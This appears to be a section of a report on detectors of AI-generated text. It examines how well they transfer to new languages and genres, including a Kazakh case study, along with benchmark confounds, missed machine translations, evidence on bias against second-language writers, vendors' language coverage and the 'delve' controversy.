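Training a detector in a language does not prepare it for every kind of text in that language. In DetectRL-X, a fine-tuned XLM-R encoder had an F1 of 99.5% when its threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1%. This fell to 88.4% on languages it had not seen in training and to 85.0% on genres it had not seen. Another encoder, mDeBERTa, fell to 95.7% on new languages and 90.9% on new genres. Both scored lower on new genres than on new languages, so a detector that a university trains on Portuguese news may still be less reliable on Portuguese essays.

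AI-edited text is even harder to classify. When detectors had to sort texts into human, AI-edited and machine-generated, mDeBERTa's F1 fell from 96.8% on familiar languages to 76.3% on new ones, compared with a drop of about two percentage points when it only had to separate human from machine text. The distinction between editing and generation evidently transfers to new languages much less well than the one between human and machine text.

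Text length also affects detection differently across languages. On the shortest texts, zero-shot detectors had F1 scores of 45% to 55% in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and 55% to 65% in the other five languages. The difference narrowed as the texts got longer. Deliberately altering machine text lowered the trained detectors' average F1 by up to 28 percentage points.

All these benchmarks use models that are now old. The newest models in DetectRL-X are from 2025, and those in CEAID include GPT-3.5. English detectors have sometimes missed most of a new model's output, so good results on older models don't guarantee good results on newer ones in other languages.

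### Kazakh as a test case

The main commercial vendors don't list Kazakh, the state language of Kazakhstan, as supported, so an institution that wants to check Kazakh text has to use whatever detector is available. Ozaman, a researcher at Nazarbayev University in Astana, collected 3,811 human passages that predate ChatGPT from an encyclopedia, news sites, the wider web, and student reports and essays published online. He also gathered 5,597 machine-generated, mixed, polished and translated passages for comparison. The models used to produce these include two built for Kazakh, KazLLM and Sherkala.

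Ozaman first tested five English-trained detectors that anyone can download. One of them, TMR, flagged 81.4% of the human passages but only 52% of the texts by four widely used models. Another, Desklib, flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays. A third, HC3, flagged none of the human or machine texts.

Changing the threshold didn't help. When Ozaman recalibrated the five detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human-written Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine-generated text, which is about what flagging 1% of passages at random would catch.

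Zero-shot detectors wrongly flagged less human text but missed much of the machine-generated text. The best of them, Binoculars with Gemma, flagged 0.8% of human passages and caught 50.3% of the text from the four widely used models. None of the 43 other zero-shot scores that Ozaman computed caught more than 24%.

Detectors fine-tuned on Kazakh ranked machine texts above human ones almost perfectly, but they flagged too many human texts at the default threshold, especially short ones. Ozaman then combined several remedies in a new detector, AINA-KK-Det. It converts Latin script to Cyrillic, its training data includes human passages cut to the typical length of machine texts, and it uses stricter thresholds for short inputs. It flags a text if either the fine-tuned mDeBERTa or Binoculars gives it a high enough score.

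| Detector | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Caught: four models used in training | Caught: KazLLM and Sherkala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars with Gemma, calibrated | 0.8% | 3.0% | 50.3% | 62% |
| mDeBERTa, default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100% | 86% |
| mDeBERTa, calibrated | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 54% |
| AINA-KK-Det | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 61.3% |

The repaired detector is clearly better than anything a Kazakh school could have downloaded before, but it is harder to show that it beats the simplest repair, which is to calibrate mDeBERTa alone. Calibrated mDeBERTa had about the same FPR and a much higher TPR on the four familiar models, and a script converter would let it read the Latin alphabet too. The repaired detector did better only on the Kazakh-built models, where it caught 98 of 160 passages instead of 87. Ozaman describes the gain from adding Binoculars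 as consistent but not established. The combination appears less sensitive to small changes in the threshold, which matters because repeated training runs of the same mDeBERTa recipe gave quite different results.

The two Kazakh-built models remain the hardest to detect. In one version, training a detector on their output raised detection to 76% for KazLLM and 80% for Sherkala, but at the default threshold the same detector flagged 82% of short human excerpts. With other training recipes, most or all of the gain disappeared. Both models write briefly and in a style close to human Kazakh, so it is difficult to flag their texts without also flagging human ones. Both are also small models derived from the same version of Llama, so it isn't clear whether their Kazakh training or something else makes them hard to detect.

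The exact figures are uncertain, partly because Ozaman worked alone and chose the final settings after seeing test results. That choice doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since the detector flagged 1.5% of human texts and caught 89% of texts by familiar models on a separate set of passages kept out of training. But this set had only 391 human passages and no student writing. Ozaman also used free or open models instead of the leading versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that most students use, and did not test commercial detectors.

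The human texts are a bigger concern, because only 33 of the 52 passages that Ozaman reread were valid, including just 6 of the 13 student texts. TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages and Fakespot flagged 9, about the same proportions as in the whole test, so broken passages don't explain the public detectors' false flags. On an earlier sample, Ozaman and Claude Opus 5.5 judged similar shares of the human passages valid, 75% and 79%, but they disagreed about 21 of the 100 human and machine texts. The detector's 0.9% false positive rate was measured on Kazakh text from the web, and nobody has measured the rate for essays collected directly from students.

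### Do the benchmarks measure authorship?

The AUROC of 0.998 for Kazakh partly reflects how the texts were collected. The human texts were extracts from published pages, while the models wrote complete short compositions, so the detectors partly learned to tell extracts from compositions. Ozaman also tested a very simple program that used only 23 surface statistics, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the frequency of punctuation and digits, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. Digits alone were a strong clue, because 86% of the human passages contained at least one, compared with 28% of the machine passages. Ozaman treats the high AUROC as an upper limit for real submissions.

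*Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, by independent researcher Stanislav Kirichenko, examines this problem using 1,882 Russian documents. People wrote 803 of them before 2022, and four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, generated the other 1,079 from 45 assignments. Kirichenko trained a classifier on 22 features of style, and its median AUROC across a series of tests was 0.997. A second classifier, given only the website or model each document came from, had a median AUROC of 1.000.

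The second result is unsurprising because each website supplied only human texts and each model only machine texts, so knowing a text's source is enough to label it. Most benchmarks have the same design, so a detector tested on one can score well by recognising traces of the source, such as a site's layout, without learning anything about human writing in general. In this collection, 124 documents contained hyphens left over from line breaks in PDF files, and all 124 were human. Kirichenko removed these hyphens, but four formatting features were still enough for an AUROC of 0.978.

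A detector that relies on such traces will fail on a new source. At the default threshold, the classifier that used only the source typically labelled every human document from an unfamiliar website as machine-generated. The style classifier did much better, with a median false positive rate of 3.8%, but the rate rose to 31% when it was tested on commercial web copy after training on none. Its near-perfect AUROC was therefore a poor guide to how often it would mislabel human writing, though these results don't prove that it had been recognising sources.

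Scores also changed when the same model wrote under different instructions. Kirichenko gave each model the same assignment with varying instructions and scored the results with a fixed style index, the trained classifier, a measure closely related to perplexity, and a language model acting as judge. A strict editorial brief raised the style index by 3.3 points out of 100 compared with a neutral one. Another change of instructions made the texts score as less machine-like on three of the measures but more machine-like according to the judge. These shifts are small and would change a verdict only near the threshold. Following a rigid template might affect a person's scores in a similar way, but the experiment compared only machine texts.

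The software that prepares a text for scoring can change a detector's verdict. In one machine-generated document, a change to the formatting marks altered which lines the software treated as headings and which as ordinary prose, but left all 14,485 characters of the extracted text unchanged. The six versions of the classifier that could be applied to the document all gave it at least a 97% probability of being machine-generated before the change, and at most 23% afterwards. This was an extreme case; across a panel of 60 documents, the same kind of change reversed an average of 2.3% of verdicts.

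Kirichenko built the classifier for this study, so its error rates don't apply to commercial products, which are trained on far more varied data. The weakness in the test design, however, extends beyond this study. A fairer benchmark would use human and machine texts from the same source, written for the same assignment and saved in the same format. Pairing texts by topic and genre, as Pangram does in training, helps but still leaves some traces of where the human texts came from.

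### Machine-translated text

Detectors often miss machine-translated text, even when they catch nearly everything a model writes from scratch. The clearest figures come from CoAT, a collection of 246,000 Russian texts that Shamardina and colleagues published in 2024, which includes output from 13 models doing several kinds of task. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, detection was 99% accurate for freely generated text and 62% for machine translation. Different models did the different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the models.

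Detectors also missed most machine translations into Kazakh. Ozaman used language models and a dedicated translation system to translate Russian web pages into Kazakh. The calibrated mDeBERTa flagged 7.9% of these translations, compared with 98.8% of the text generated by familiar models. XLM-R flagged 17% of the translations, and Binoculars with Gemma flagged 8.2%. A translation follows the content and sentence order of its source, so it probably contains fewer of the patterns that detectors recognise in freely generated text.

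A low flagging rate for machine-translated writing is desirable only if the rules allow translation, since otherwise detectors are missing violations. Even where translation is allowed, people can't assume that detectors will always pass their translated writing. The tools researchers tested in 2023 were less accurate on human writing after software translated it into English, so whether detectors tend to flag or pass translated writing may depend on the language and the detector.

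Machine translation also makes it harder to build a good detector for a small language. Some of the passages labelled "human" in Ozaman's collection read like machine translation. A detector trained on many such passages may learn to classify machine-translated Kazakh as human. Testing it on other passages from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because the test labels would have the same error.

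## Whether detectors are biased against second-language writers

Some detectors wrongly flag second-language writers much more often than native speakers, but many do not. The largest gap on record comes from the March 2023 versions of seven detectors, which flagged an average of 61% of English essays by Chinese test-takers, compared with 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. Later studies with more essays or closer comparisons have mostly found smaller differences or none.

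### Bias and low accuracy

A detector is biased against second-language writers if, at the same threshold, it has a higher FPR for them than for other honest writers. With *s* for the score and τ for the threshold, the size of the bias is

Pr(*s* ≥ τ | human, second-language writer) − Pr(*s* ≥ τ | human, native speaker).

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 honest writers, half of them second-language writers and half native speakers. If it flags 40% of each group, it wrongly flags 400 people, which makes it very inaccurate but unbiased. A detector that flags 2% of the second-language writers and 0.2% of the native speakers is far more accurate, but it is biased, because ten of the 11 people it wrongly flags are second-language writers. The gap between the groups also depends on the detector's threshold, and disappears when the threshold is low enough to flag everyone or high enough to flag no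 one.

Some studies use "bias" to mean something other than a difference in FPR. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, tested ten detectors on English essays by 2,569 writers, nearly all of them Asian learners of English, and on machine-generated essays that imitated these writers. They report that all ten detectors were biased by proficiency level. However, they measured accuracy on human and machine texts together, with twelve machine texts for every human one, so if a group's FPR doubled from 5% to 10%, its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Binoculars was more accurate for learners (94% to 95%) than for native speakers (90%), but that difference almost certainly comes from the machine texts. The study is therefore poor evidence for or against bias in false accusations.

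### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and were written in 2020 or earlier. The detectors were Originality.ai, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, a checker from Quill and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector.

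The average false positive rate was 61.2% on the TOEFL essays and 5.2% on the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A teacher who suspected a student and tried several tools would almost always have found one that flagged the essay. Even the best of the seven flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, according to Al Ali and colleagues.

Liang and colleagues suspected that limited vocabulary caused the false flags, because the 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. They had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average share flagged fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose to 56.7%. Some of the new flags on the American essays may have been correct detections of ChatGPT's wording. But ChatGPT also edited the TOEFL essays,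 and they were flagged less often, so the experiment is good evidence that word choice affected these detectors.

The study by Liang and colleagues is weaker evidence of the size of the bias. It used only 179 essays, and the two groups of writers differed in age, country and assignment as well as first language. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and note that most of their detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. A 2024 study by Verma and colleagues, cited in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026), also found a gap for learners of English but could not separate the effect of language from that of essay length. Later in 2023, *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* concluded that a bias was plausible but that there was not yet enough evidence to assert one.

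The usual explanation for the bias has three steps:

1. Second-language writing is more predictable than native speakers' writing.
2. Detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine.
3. Detectors therefore flag second-language writers more often.

Researchers have since tested each step, sometimes on the same essays.

### Is second-language writing more predictable?

Liang's TOEFL essays, written in English by second-language writers, have lower perplexity than the American essays. When Al Ali and colleagues rescored both sets with a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, the averages were about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. Liang and colleagues also compared abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the main language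 had lower perplexity, with a p-value of 0.035. This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.07.

In Czech, the difference is reversed. Al Ali and colleagues found an average perplexity of about 32 for 450 essays by learners and 24 for 450 by native schoolchildren. They explain that a limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but mistakes make it less so, because a language model gives a misspelt word a low probability. Czech has many more word endings than English, and so more opportunities for mistakes. Learners' writing also became more predictable as they improved. In 29 essays by proficient learners, perplexity was about 19, not significantly different from the 17 for native speakers aged 16 to 18.

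Mistakes seem to have a similar effect in English. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by second-language writers, obtained from an editing company, with the versions its native-speaking editors produced. Scores based on log-likelihood, which rise as wording becomes more predictable, went up very slightly after editing, and tended to go up more when the editors had changed more. If the writers' English had been too predictable, editing might have lowered the scores. The most predictable second-language writing is probably plain, with a small vocabulary and few mistakes.

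The Llama scores also give an idea of how much bias predictability alone could cause. Log-perplexity roughly follows a normal distribution. Its average is 2.50 for the TOEFL essays, with a standard deviation of 0.39, and 2.99 for the American essays, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Suppose a detector uses nothing but log-perplexity and has a threshold that flags 5% of the American essays. The threshold is then

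2.99 − 1.645 × 0.44 = 2.27,

and about 27% of the TOEFL essays fall below it. The same calculation in Czech, with a threshold that flags 5% of the native schoolchildren, flags only about 3% of the learners. A detector of this kind would be strongly biased in English and slightly biased the other way in Czech. But 27% is less than half of the 61% that Liang and colleagues measured, so either the detectors of 2023 separated the two groups more sharply than Llama does or something besides perplexity contributed.

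### Do detectors treat predictable writing as machine-made?

A detector that simply looks for low perplexity flags predictable text by design. Binoculars, however, corrects for the predictability of the context, and weak correlations with perplexity in Czech suggest that trained detectors may hardly use predictability at all.

Al Ali and colleagues also gave Liang's English essays to Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with log-perplexity (between 0 and 0.04, and in the opposite direction to the one the argument predicts), so something other than predictability must have caused most of that gap. One possibility is that the detector was trained on few human essays of this kind, since trained detectors often fail on writing that is missing from their training data. A detector can therefore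 be unfair even if its scores don't depend on perplexity.

Park and colleagues ran 13 free detectors on documents before and after editing. For the 104,752 pairs from before 2023, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32% after editing, while the share flagged by a trained detector called MAGE fell from 17% to 8%. MAGE's scores dropped by an average of 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. A second-language writer who pays for editing could therefore become less likely to be flagged by one detector but more likely to be flagged by another.

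The overall FPRs in this study ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on word ranks, partly because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them, without calibration. The changes after editing are more informative, although the paper's tables give different figures for their size and only seven detectors had shifts large enough to matter in practice. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can show sensitivity to style but not bias between groups. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

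### Comparisons of larger groups

The gap can disappear when a detector is trained on the kind of essay it will judge. Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test run by their employer, ETS. These detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy and showed no bias against second-language writers. All the human writers had taken the same test, so the comparison is fairer than one between Chinese test-takers and American schoolchildren. But a testing company has thousands of suitable essays to train on, and a teacher using a general-purpose detector does not, so the teacher may get worse results.

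Stowe and colleagues tested 16 publicly available detectors, some of them versions of the same program, on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Schools had classed the writers of 10,664 essays as English-language learners, a label that may leave out second-language pupils who have become fluent. Twelve detectors tended to flag these pupils' essays more often than other pupils' essays, and four tended to flag them less often. The average difference was 0.18 for one version of DeTeCtive and 0.14 for Ghostbuster, but below 0.025 in either direction for ten detectors.

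The researchers then used regression to estimate how gender, race, second-language status and economic disadvantage each affected each detector's errors, which gave 64 effects. They treated an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for more than 5% of the regression's predictive power. Only 12 effects met both criteria. Four of these concerned second-language status, and all four disadvantaged second-language pupils.

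The four detectors responsible were mostly inaccurate, with AUROCs of 0.26, 0.48, 0.67 and 0.81 on a separate test with human and machine essays. The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.99 and a difference of only 0.001 between second-language pupils and the rest. In general, the better a detector ranked essays, the less its errors depended on the characteristics the researchers measured. That is encouraging for English schoolwork, but Desklib also flagged four-fifths of Ozaman's Kazakh student reports and essays, so its fairness on American essays can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

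The regression may understate the bias because it adjusted for perplexity. If a detector flags second-language pupils because their writing is predictable, the adjustment removes part of that effect. A pupil facing an accusation is affected by the whole difference, whatever its cause. Stowe and colleagues also used much more lenient thresholds than a school should, setting each one so that false flags and misses were about equally common. The gaps could be different at an FPR of 1%.

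Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White second-language pupils significantly more often than essays by other pupils, while only one did so for White second-language pupils. Stowe and colleagues conclude that the bias falls disproportionately on non-White pupils. But they had 9,443 essays by non-White second-language pupils and 1,221 by White ones, so an effect had to be nearly three times as large to reach significance among the White pupils. This difference in sample size may explain some of the contrast. The results by ethnicity are harder to dismiss, as most detectors flagged essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils more often and those by Black pupils less often.

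Human readers were no better at avoiding mistakes. Three expert annotators judged a set of 800 human and machine texts and were right between 45% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. None showed a statistically significant bias, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one in either direction. One annotator flagged native speakers' texts 13 percentage points more often than those of second-language pupils, and even that difference was not significant.

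Al Ali and colleagues compared three detectors on Czech essays by learners and native speakers. The table gives the share of these human-written essays that each detector wrongly flagged as machine-generated.

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Proficient learners | Native speakers aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
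| Fine-tuned Czech encoder | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 3.5% |

None of the three detectors was consistently more likely to flag learners' essays. The encoder was unusable, but it flagged most of the essays by proficient writers in both groups. The last two columns are based on only 29 essays each, so a real difference could easily be missed.

An earlier version of the encoder shows how a test can create the appearance of bias. It flagged 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the native schoolchildren's. Non-breaking spaces in the schoolchildren's essays had lowered their rate, which rose to 58% once the researchers replaced the spaces. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* criticises fairness studies for looking only at attributes of the writer, such as language or dialect. Such studies can miss formatting effects like this one. The spaces don't explain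 every gap, though, since the same version also flagged 26 of the 29 proficient learners but only 18 of the 29 older native speakers.

### Commercial detectors since 2023

Few independent studies have tested commercial detectors on second-language English. The largest, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found very low FPRs for Pangram and GPTZero and no sign of a higher rate for international applicants. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three products on 72 abstracts from journal articles published by 2021, half by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and half by authors elsewhere. The table compares Pratama's FPRs with those for Liang's essays. The product called DetectGPT is a website, not the research method of the same name.

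| Detector | Human texts | Second-language writers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, 2023 | TOEFL and American school essays | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Plagramme, 2025 | The same essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | Journal abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| ZeroGPT | Journal abstracts | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| DetectGPT (website) | Journal abstracts | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Each group had 36 abstracts, so the gap is two abstracts for ZeroGPT and three for DetectGPT, and neither is evidence of bias. Pratama concludes that the more accurate tools are more biased, even on original writing, but GPTZero was the most accurate of the three and flagged no original abstracts from either group. With groups this small, its true FPR could still be as high as about 8% in either one. Sorting authors by institution is also crude, because a Chinese researcher at a university in Toronto would count as a native speaker.

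Plagramme's 23.1% is the most worrying of the recent figures, because the essays resemble those that many second-language students write. The figure may partly reflect other differences between TOEFL essays and American school essays, and Plagramme may be less accurate in English than Pangram or GPTZero. None of these studies tested Pangram or a current version of GPTZero on exam essays by second-language writers, so they don't settle that question. The admissions essays came from graduates who had time to revise, and students writing for half an hour under supervision may write quite differently.

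Companies that sell detectors have published favorable results of their own. Turnitin responded to Liang and colleagues by reporting a significant gap only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Originality.ai ran its detectors on Pratama's abstracts and announced exceptional results in *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*. Turnitin's claim about length is plausible because detectors generally make more mistakes on short texts, but both companies have an interest in the outcome.

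The three-step argument works best for detectors that depend on perplexity and for correct, simple English. It fails at the first step in Czech and at the second for many trained detectors. Those detectors can still be biased for other reasons, so a university has to measure the false positive rate on its own second-language students' writing. This takes at least several hundred essays known to be written by humans.

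### Writers who correct or translate with AI

Second-language writers have more reason than others to ask a language model for help. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) reports that 98% of scientific publications are in English. It also cites a study in which readers rated the scientific quality of abstracts higher when the English sounded native, although the content was identical. Many researchers can't afford a human editor, but a chatbot can fix their English for little or nothing.

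If second-language writers use models to correct their essays more often than native speakers do, even an unbiased detector can flag them more often. Suppose a detector flags 1% of unaided essays and 20% of essays that a model has corrected, whoever wrote them. If 10% of native speakers and 50% of second-language writers use a model for corrections, the detector flags 2.9% of the native speakers and 10.5% of the second-language writers. If the rules allow such corrections, all these flags are false accusations, and second-language writers are more than three times as likely to face one.

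Real detectors may add to the inequality. Pratama had ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro improve the readability of all 72 abstracts. GPTZero rated 25% of the improved abstracts by second-language authors as 100% AI, compared with 11% of those by native speakers. Its average scores for the two groups were 45% and 31%, a significant difference, but the test counted each abstract twice, once for each model, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The other two detectors showed no significant difference. The model mattered more than the author's group, since GPTZero gave the 100% rating to 28% of the Gemini versions and 8% of the ChatGPT versions.

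Pratama sees this as bias in GPTZero, but the models may have changed the second-language abstracts more because there was more to correct. In that case, GPTZero would have been right to find more AI wording in them. Counting the words each model changed would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't report those counts. For an author whose journal permits language help, the explanation makes little difference, because a rating of 100% AI is wrong either way.

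The effect of AI editing also seems to have reversed for some detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that it made the detectors they tested much less likely to flag second-language essays. By 2026, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram flagged more than half of human essays after a model had made only minor corrections. A student who relies on the earlier finding and polishes an essay with AI could now be accused because of it.

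Translation raises the same problem in a more extreme form, and detectors have treated translated writing inconsistently. A school that allows correction or translation should therefore include corrected and translated texts by second-language writers among the human examples it uses to set the detector's threshold. The threshold will probably have to rise, and the detector will then miss more essays written entirely by a model.

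## What is known about writers and users in the Global South

Discussions of second-language writers often include people in the Global South, although many of them have written in English, Spanish or Portuguese since childhood. There is much less evidence about these writers than about second-language writers. Vendors list the languages their detectors support, so gaps in coverage are easy to document. Some Nigerian and Kenyan writers say that readers mistake their formal English for a chatbot's. Their accounts are plausible, but they don't show how often this happens.

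### What the term covers

"Global South" is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, many of them former colonies. It is a poor guide to the language people write in. Brazilians write in Portuguese and most Mexicans in Spanish, and the major detectors support at least one of the two. English is an official language in both Trinidad and Nigeria, but most Nigerians learn it at school. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) lists 29 countries and territories of the Global South where English is official or widely used, and omits India. A Welsh speaker in Cardiff lives in a rich country but writes in a language that Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram do not support. A single false positive rate for "the Global South" would average over such different writers that it would be of little use to a teacher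 in Lagos or São Paulo.

### Languages without a detector

When Ozaman checked the vendors' support pages on 11 October 2026, Turnitin offered AI detection in seven languages, including Arabic, added in August, and Turkish, German and Dutch, announced on 6 October (Turnitin, 2026). GPTZero listed 24 languages in September 2026, and Pangram's *Multilingual AI Detector* listed 24 in December 2025.

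| Vendor | Languages | Supported, for example | Not listed, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 7 | Arabic, English, Spanish, Turkish | French, Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili |
| GPTZero | 24 | Arabic, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Swahili |
| Pangram | 24 | Arabic, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Urdu | Indonesian, Bengali, Swahili |

Together, the three vendors cover 30 languages, none of which originated in sub-Saharan Africa. The Media Diversity Institute's *Exploited Labour, Invisible Voices* reports that Africa has more than 2,000 living languages. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the problem, because schools and newspapers use far fewer languages than people speak. But the missing languages include some that millions of people write, such as Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers, and Swahili, which had its own composition paper alongside the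 English one in Kenya's former primary-school leaving exam.

Some gaps in language coverage affect rich and poor countries alike. Turnitin's AI detection doesn't work in French, so a university in Dakar or Paris can't use it on most of its coursework. Pangram says it chose languages that represent most of those used on the internet, which gives low-resource languages the lowest priority.

Other companies promise much more. In *AI Content Search Module*, the vendor StrikePlagiarism.com claims to cover more than 100 languages with over 94% accuracy. Its detector could still fail completely in some of them, since a detector that was perfect in 88 languages and guessed in the other 12 would average 94%. Pangram gives separate figures for several languages, including a false positive rate of 0.10% in Arabic and 0.00% in Hindi, but these come from its own tests.

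When a text is in an unsupported language, Turnitin produces no report and Pangram returns "Unsupported Language". This leaves machine-generated text unchecked, but it also avoids false accusations. Writers face a greater risk from tools that classify any text, such as the public detector that flagged four-fifths of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-generated.

### The dispute over "delve"

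In April 2024 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on X about an unsolicited email that proposed a new project and used the word "delve". He called the word a sign that ChatGPT had written the text, according to Pulse Nigeria. Many Nigerians objected. TheCable collected replies from people who said that "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian English and that others would now use the word to accuse bright Nigerians of cheating.

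Graham was right that chatbots overused "delve." Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 biomedical abstracts. It used "delve" and its other forms about 218 times per million words, compared with about once per million in human abstracts from 2020. But how strongly the word suggests that a chatbot wrote a text also depends on how often the suspected person would use it.

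Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted pairs of neighbouring words in Nigerian and American English and in answers by two Meta chat models. About 12 pairs per million contained "delve" in the Nigerian texts and 3 in the American ones, compared with 31 for Llama 2 and 49 for Llama 3.1. At these rates, finding one such pair in a text should multiply the odds that one of these models wrote it, rather than an American, by 10 to 16. If the alternative is a Nigerian writer, the odds should rise by a factor of only 2.5 to 4.

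These figures are very uncertain, because the Nigerian texts contained only five such pairs. One use of the word can produce two pairs, so there may have been as few as three uses. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which "delve" and similar words were especially common, though they had only about a million words for most varieties. It is therefore plausible but unproven that Nigerians use "delve" more than Americans do.

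"Delve" was also becoming outdated as a clue. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with the newer GPT-4o mini, the rate of "delve" fell to about 42 per million words, while the rate of "underscore" and its other forms rose from about 89 to more than 2,700.

### Accounts of accusation

The best-known Kenyan account is marcusolang's *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*. After spending days on a proposal, the writer was asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. The writer attributes this style to Kenyan schools, where pupils learned to open exam compositions with a proverb, use impressive synonyms and link every paragraph to the next. The writer traces this formal English to colonial rule and argues that chatbots sound similar because they were trained on formal writing too.

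The essay also argues that detectors are bound to flag such prose because it is predictable. That may be true of detectors that rely on perplexity, but many trained detectors hardly use it. In the incident itself, a reader made the accusation, and the essay does not mention any use of a detector.

In Trinidad, readers accused Jamir Nazir of using AI after he won the Caribbean regional award of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, partly because Pangram had flagged his story. Nazir says he wrote it himself, using speech-to-text software because health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the question was still unresolved on 2 June. The critics included Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian who won the same regional award in 2015, so unfamiliarity with Caribbean English can't explain all the suspicion. The case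 is evidence of a false positive only if Nazir's account is true.

Global Voices also repeats a third-hand account of a Trinidadian secondary school that sets a maximum AI score for coursework. A student there reportedly adds mistakes to stay below the limit and then loses marks for them.

These accounts can't show how often accusations are wrong. People who did use a chatbot have little reason to write about being caught, so most published accounts probably come from people who say they are innocent.

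### Did annotators in Africa shape chatbot style?

Companies pay people, called annotators, to rate a chatbot's answers during training. Many annotators work in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern suggested that chatbots may have learned to use the word "delve" from African annotators. If this is right, people whose English resembles that of the annotators could be more likely to be falsely accused of using a chatbot.

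In a 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward tested part of this idea by showing 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, pairs of scientific abstracts on the same subject. One abstract in each pair had more of the words that Llama uses more often after training on annotators' ratings. Participants preferred that version 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The preference is then only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance.

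Even if the preference is real, the experiment can't link it to African English, because there was no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations, including the annotators' youth and a tendency to treat impressive words as a sign of quality when skimming. They also excluded every abstract containing "delve", because people already associated the word with AI. In their 2024 study, participants in India preferred the version without the typical chatbot words about 58% of the time when the other version had "delve" in its first sentence. By then, the publicity may have put people off the word, so neither experiment shows what annotators preferred when companies trained the first chatbots.

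Chooi's evidence comes from a change in the annotation industry. Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, which would mean that Nigerians probably helped train only the older model. To test for their influence, Chooi compared word pairs using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. The measure of closeness to Nigerian English was

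distance(model, American English) − distance(model, Nigerian English).

This number rose when Meta turned the basic version of Llama 2 into a chatbot, and fell slightly for Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 chatbot also used "it is" more often than "it's", which fits the formal style that Nigerian schools teach.

However, the Nigerian sample contained only written English, while word pairs typical of the American sample, such as "do you" and "I was", suggest that it included more conversation. Any training that made a model more formal could therefore seem to move it towards Nigerian English. Chooi replies that Llama 3.1 should then have become more formal too, but Meta may have trained the later model to sound more casual. The results for "delve" don't support the hypothesis much either, because Llama 3.1 used the word more often than Llama 2 did.

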